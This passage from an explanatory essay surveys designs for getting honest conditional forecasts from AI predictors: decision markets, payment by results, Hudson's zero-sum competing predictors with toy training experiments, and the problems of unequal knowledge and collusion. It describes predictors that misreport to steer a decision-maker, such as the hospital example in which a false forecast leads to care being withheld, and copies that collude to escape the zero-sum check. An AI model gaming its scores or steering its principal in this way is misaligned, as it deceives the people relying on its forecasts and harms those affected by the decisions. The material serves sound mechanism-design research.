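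Later work made these markets easier to run. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) let experts trade securities with the same expected payoff as the scores. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used the scores to train simulated agents whose separate information had to be combined. Both versions still require taking bad actions occasionally.

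### Paying the expert by results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer still have the decision-maker always follow the expert's recommendation, but the expert receives or buys shares in the result. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the action succeeds and nothing if it fails. The price starts at zero and rises as the expert buys, reaching 0.25 after a quarter of a share and 0.5 after half a share. The expert buys until the price equals the chance of success, so the size of the purchase reveals that chance.

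For the action that succeeds half the time, the expert buys half a share for 0.125. The half share is worth 0.25 on average, so the profit is 0.125. The other action yields a profit of only 0.031, so the expert recommends the first. This profit is half the score under the rule G = p², which made a predictor favour bank runs. Favouring one outcome is useful here because the designer has chosen that outcome. The expert still has an incentive to influence events, but now towards what the principal (the person paying for the advice) wants.

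Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as how widely the results might vary, would tempt the expert to recommend an action whose outcome is easy to predict, even one that is certain to fail.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by also assuming that the expected values of any two actions differ by at least some margin that the principal knows. The principal pays the expert an amount equal to the result, plus an accuracy bonus no larger than the margin. If the margin is 0.2, the worse action in the example can earn the expert at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. The better one earns 0.5 before any bonus, so the expert recommends it and then reports its full forecast honestly.

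Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when there are several experts, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, which rules out the short-selling that ordinary markets allow. A scheme that strictly rewards honesty must also pay experts whose information turns out to be worthless.

The larger difficulty for AI is that rewarding results requires someone to specify what counts as a good result. Symmetric rules avoid this requirement. Hudson adds that rewarding results can fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or can report. For example, a predictor rewarded according to how satisfied people say they are has an incentive to change what they say.

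### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson keeps symmetric scores and adds at least one more predictor. Each predictor's payment is

S_i = s(p_i, q) − average of s(p_j, q) over the other predictors

Here s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score, p_i is predictor i's forecast for the action taken, and q is the true probability under that action. With two predictors, each one's reward is its own score minus the other's. Steering the decision-maker towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict raises the scores of two accurate predictors equally, so a predictor can increase its reward only by being more accurate than its rival.

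The decision-maker also needs a way to settle disagreements between predictors. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives it, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose both predictors in Othman and Sandholm's example report 20% for the better action. The decision-maker takes the worse one, and both predictors earn zero. Either could gain by honestly reporting 50% instead. The decision-maker would switch to the better action, and the honest predictor would score −0.693 against its rival's −0.916, earning the difference of 0.223.

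Overstating the worse action's chance of success fails too. If both predictors put that chance at 60%, the decision-maker takes the action. Either predictor can then correct its own forecast to 25% and score 0.253, without changing the decision, because its rival still forecasts 60%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the predictors forecast it honestly.

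Hudson's hospital, where patients get extra care only if their predicted chance of dying is above 70%, gives a sense of the stakes. For the patients whose risk the care would cut from 90% to 20%, the outcome depends on the design:

- A single predictor that gives one forecast reports exactly 70%, so the hospital withholds the care and 90% of these patients die.
- A single predictor that gives conditional forecasts would earn a quadratic score of 0.68 for the honest pair, 90% without care and 20% with it. It earns 0.82 by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital again withholds the care, the 90% forecast proves correct, and 90% die.
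- With two competing predictors, suppose one claims a 95% risk with care and the other reports 20%. The hospital acts on the more hopeful forecast and gives the care. The honest predictor beats its rival by 1.125 points, and 20% of the patients die.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only this zero-sum form can provide the guarantee, apart from an added term that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident. The proof does not cover payment by results, which is not symmetric.

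A principal with many options needs few comparisons. With 1,000 actions, the principal can split them in half, ask for forecasts conditional on the final choice falling in each half, keep the better half and repeat for about ten rounds. A single comparison is enough if the principal first asks a predictor which action will win, then compares that action with all the others together.

The predictors have weaker reasons to be honest about actions that the principal doesn't take. A small lie about such an action doesn't lower a predictor's score, but a gross one is risky, because the rival can make the action look good enough that the principal takes it, and then score higher for being more accurate. The principal could make honesty strictly better for every action by always choosing one on which the predictors disagree, but then the slightest error in a forecast would make the choice random.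 A safer method is to randomise among the actions that the principal would be willing to take knowing the truth. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this never requires the principal to take a disastrous action.

### Zero-sum training in a toy environment

Hudson tested the idea with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user chose an action at random, with higher probability for actions that had better forecasts. The training included the influence term so that the predictors could learn to steer the user's choice.

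With the ordinary logarithmic score, accuracy on the chosen action rose higher than under any other method, but accuracy averaged over all eight actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because a predictor with a bad forecast for an action gained by steering the user away from it. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy increased and the user's results kept improving.

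Hudson used two versions of the zero-sum score. In the "exact" version, a model competes against a frozen copy of itself. The two scores are always equal, so the term for changes in the choice of action is multiplied by zero, which leaves only the accuracy term. This version is therefore almost identical to training with a stop-gradient. The other version uses *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to draw two slightly different forecasts from one model.

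In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer outcomes. Dropout competition reversed this behaviour faster and more completely than removing the influence term from training. It also did better than the exact version, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more predictors.

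These experiments confirm that gradient training follows the incentives in the theory, at least for small networks. The networks did not reason about their rivals, so the results are weak evidence about predictors that could.

### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can again gain by steering the principal. Suppose two predictors agree that the best action succeeds 50% of the time. A second action succeeds 40% of the time, but only one predictor knows this, and its rival reports 10%. If both report what they believe, the principal takes the best action and they tie. If the better-informed predictor instead claims 51% for the second action, the principal takes that one, and the chance of success falls from 50% to 40%. Under the quadratic rule, the better-informed predictor then beats its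 rival by about 0.16 on average, because 51% is closer than 10% to the true 40%.

The trader in the hiring market had the same motive, because that market also pays people for being more accurate than someone else. A rival that anticipated the trick might change its own forecast, but Hudson's theorem no longer guarantees honesty.

Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, because the predictors then have the same knowledge. In the toy experiments, the dropout forecasts differed slightly, but the models still did not learn to steer.

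However, using copies makes collusion easier. The two scores always add up to zero, so colluding can't raise or lower their total. Two copies that make the same false report each score zero, just as two honest copies do. If each copy treats its own report as evidence of what the other will report, as in the evidential reasoning that Greaves examined, it expects to score zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. Even a slight preference about the outcome could then determine what both copies report. Training the predictors separately might break this link, but it would also make their knowledge less equal.

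Coordination between predictors can sometimes help the principal. A principal who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts may prefer to average all of them. For principals who maximise expected value, Hudson proves that averaging works with two predictors, but it can fail with three. Suppose two actions have true chances of success of 90% and 85%, and all three predictors report 0% for the first and 85% for the second. A predictor acting alone can raise the first action's average to at most 33% and lower the second's to 57%, so the principal still takes the second action. Two predictors acting together could get the principal to take the first action by reporting 90% and 0%. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups of them can coordinate.

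Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simpler design in which many predictors each earn an ordinary score and the published forecast is their weighted average. A predictor with 1% of the weight has 1% of the influence. In the bank example, under the quadratic rule, its best report would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance of a run. If every predictor has this little weight, the published forecast is close to a fixed point in any equilibrium, though it could be near either 10% or 90%. A hundred copies of one model might also act as a single predictor with full influence.

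### What each design asks of the principal

| Design | What the predictor reports honestly | Main limit on usefulness | What the principal must commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The outcome if nobody reads the answer | The answer may be wrong once people react to it | Leaving some answers unread and not asking again |
| Conditional forecasts from one predictor | Often only the forecast for the chosen action | The predictor can steer the choice | Nothing beyond using the forecasts |
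| Randomised decisions | The forecasts for every action | Bad choices and very large payments | Taking every action with a known probability |
| Payment by results | The best action and its expected value | Little other detail | A measure of success, chosen in advance |
| Competing predictors | The forecast for the best action | Needs shared knowledge and no collusion | A fixed way to settle disagreements |

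Randomised decisions are hard to defend for the hospital, because it would sometimes have to withhold care that cuts the death rate from 90% to 20%. Payment by results is the simplest choice if survival is all that matters, since deaths are easy to count. If the hospital also cares about pain, disability and cost, competing predictors can forecast all of these without anyone having to assign each a numerical value. With competing predictors, though, the hospital would have to act on the more favourable forecast even when it suspected that forecast was wrong.

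The newspaper is a harder case because thousands of depositors act on its forecast and no single principal chooses for them. The counterfactual oracle is the only design in the table that fits this case directly, but the depositors' reactions would make the oracle's forecasts inaccurate. A regulator deciding whether to guarantee the bank's deposits could use any of the other designs, as long as the depositors never saw the forecasts.
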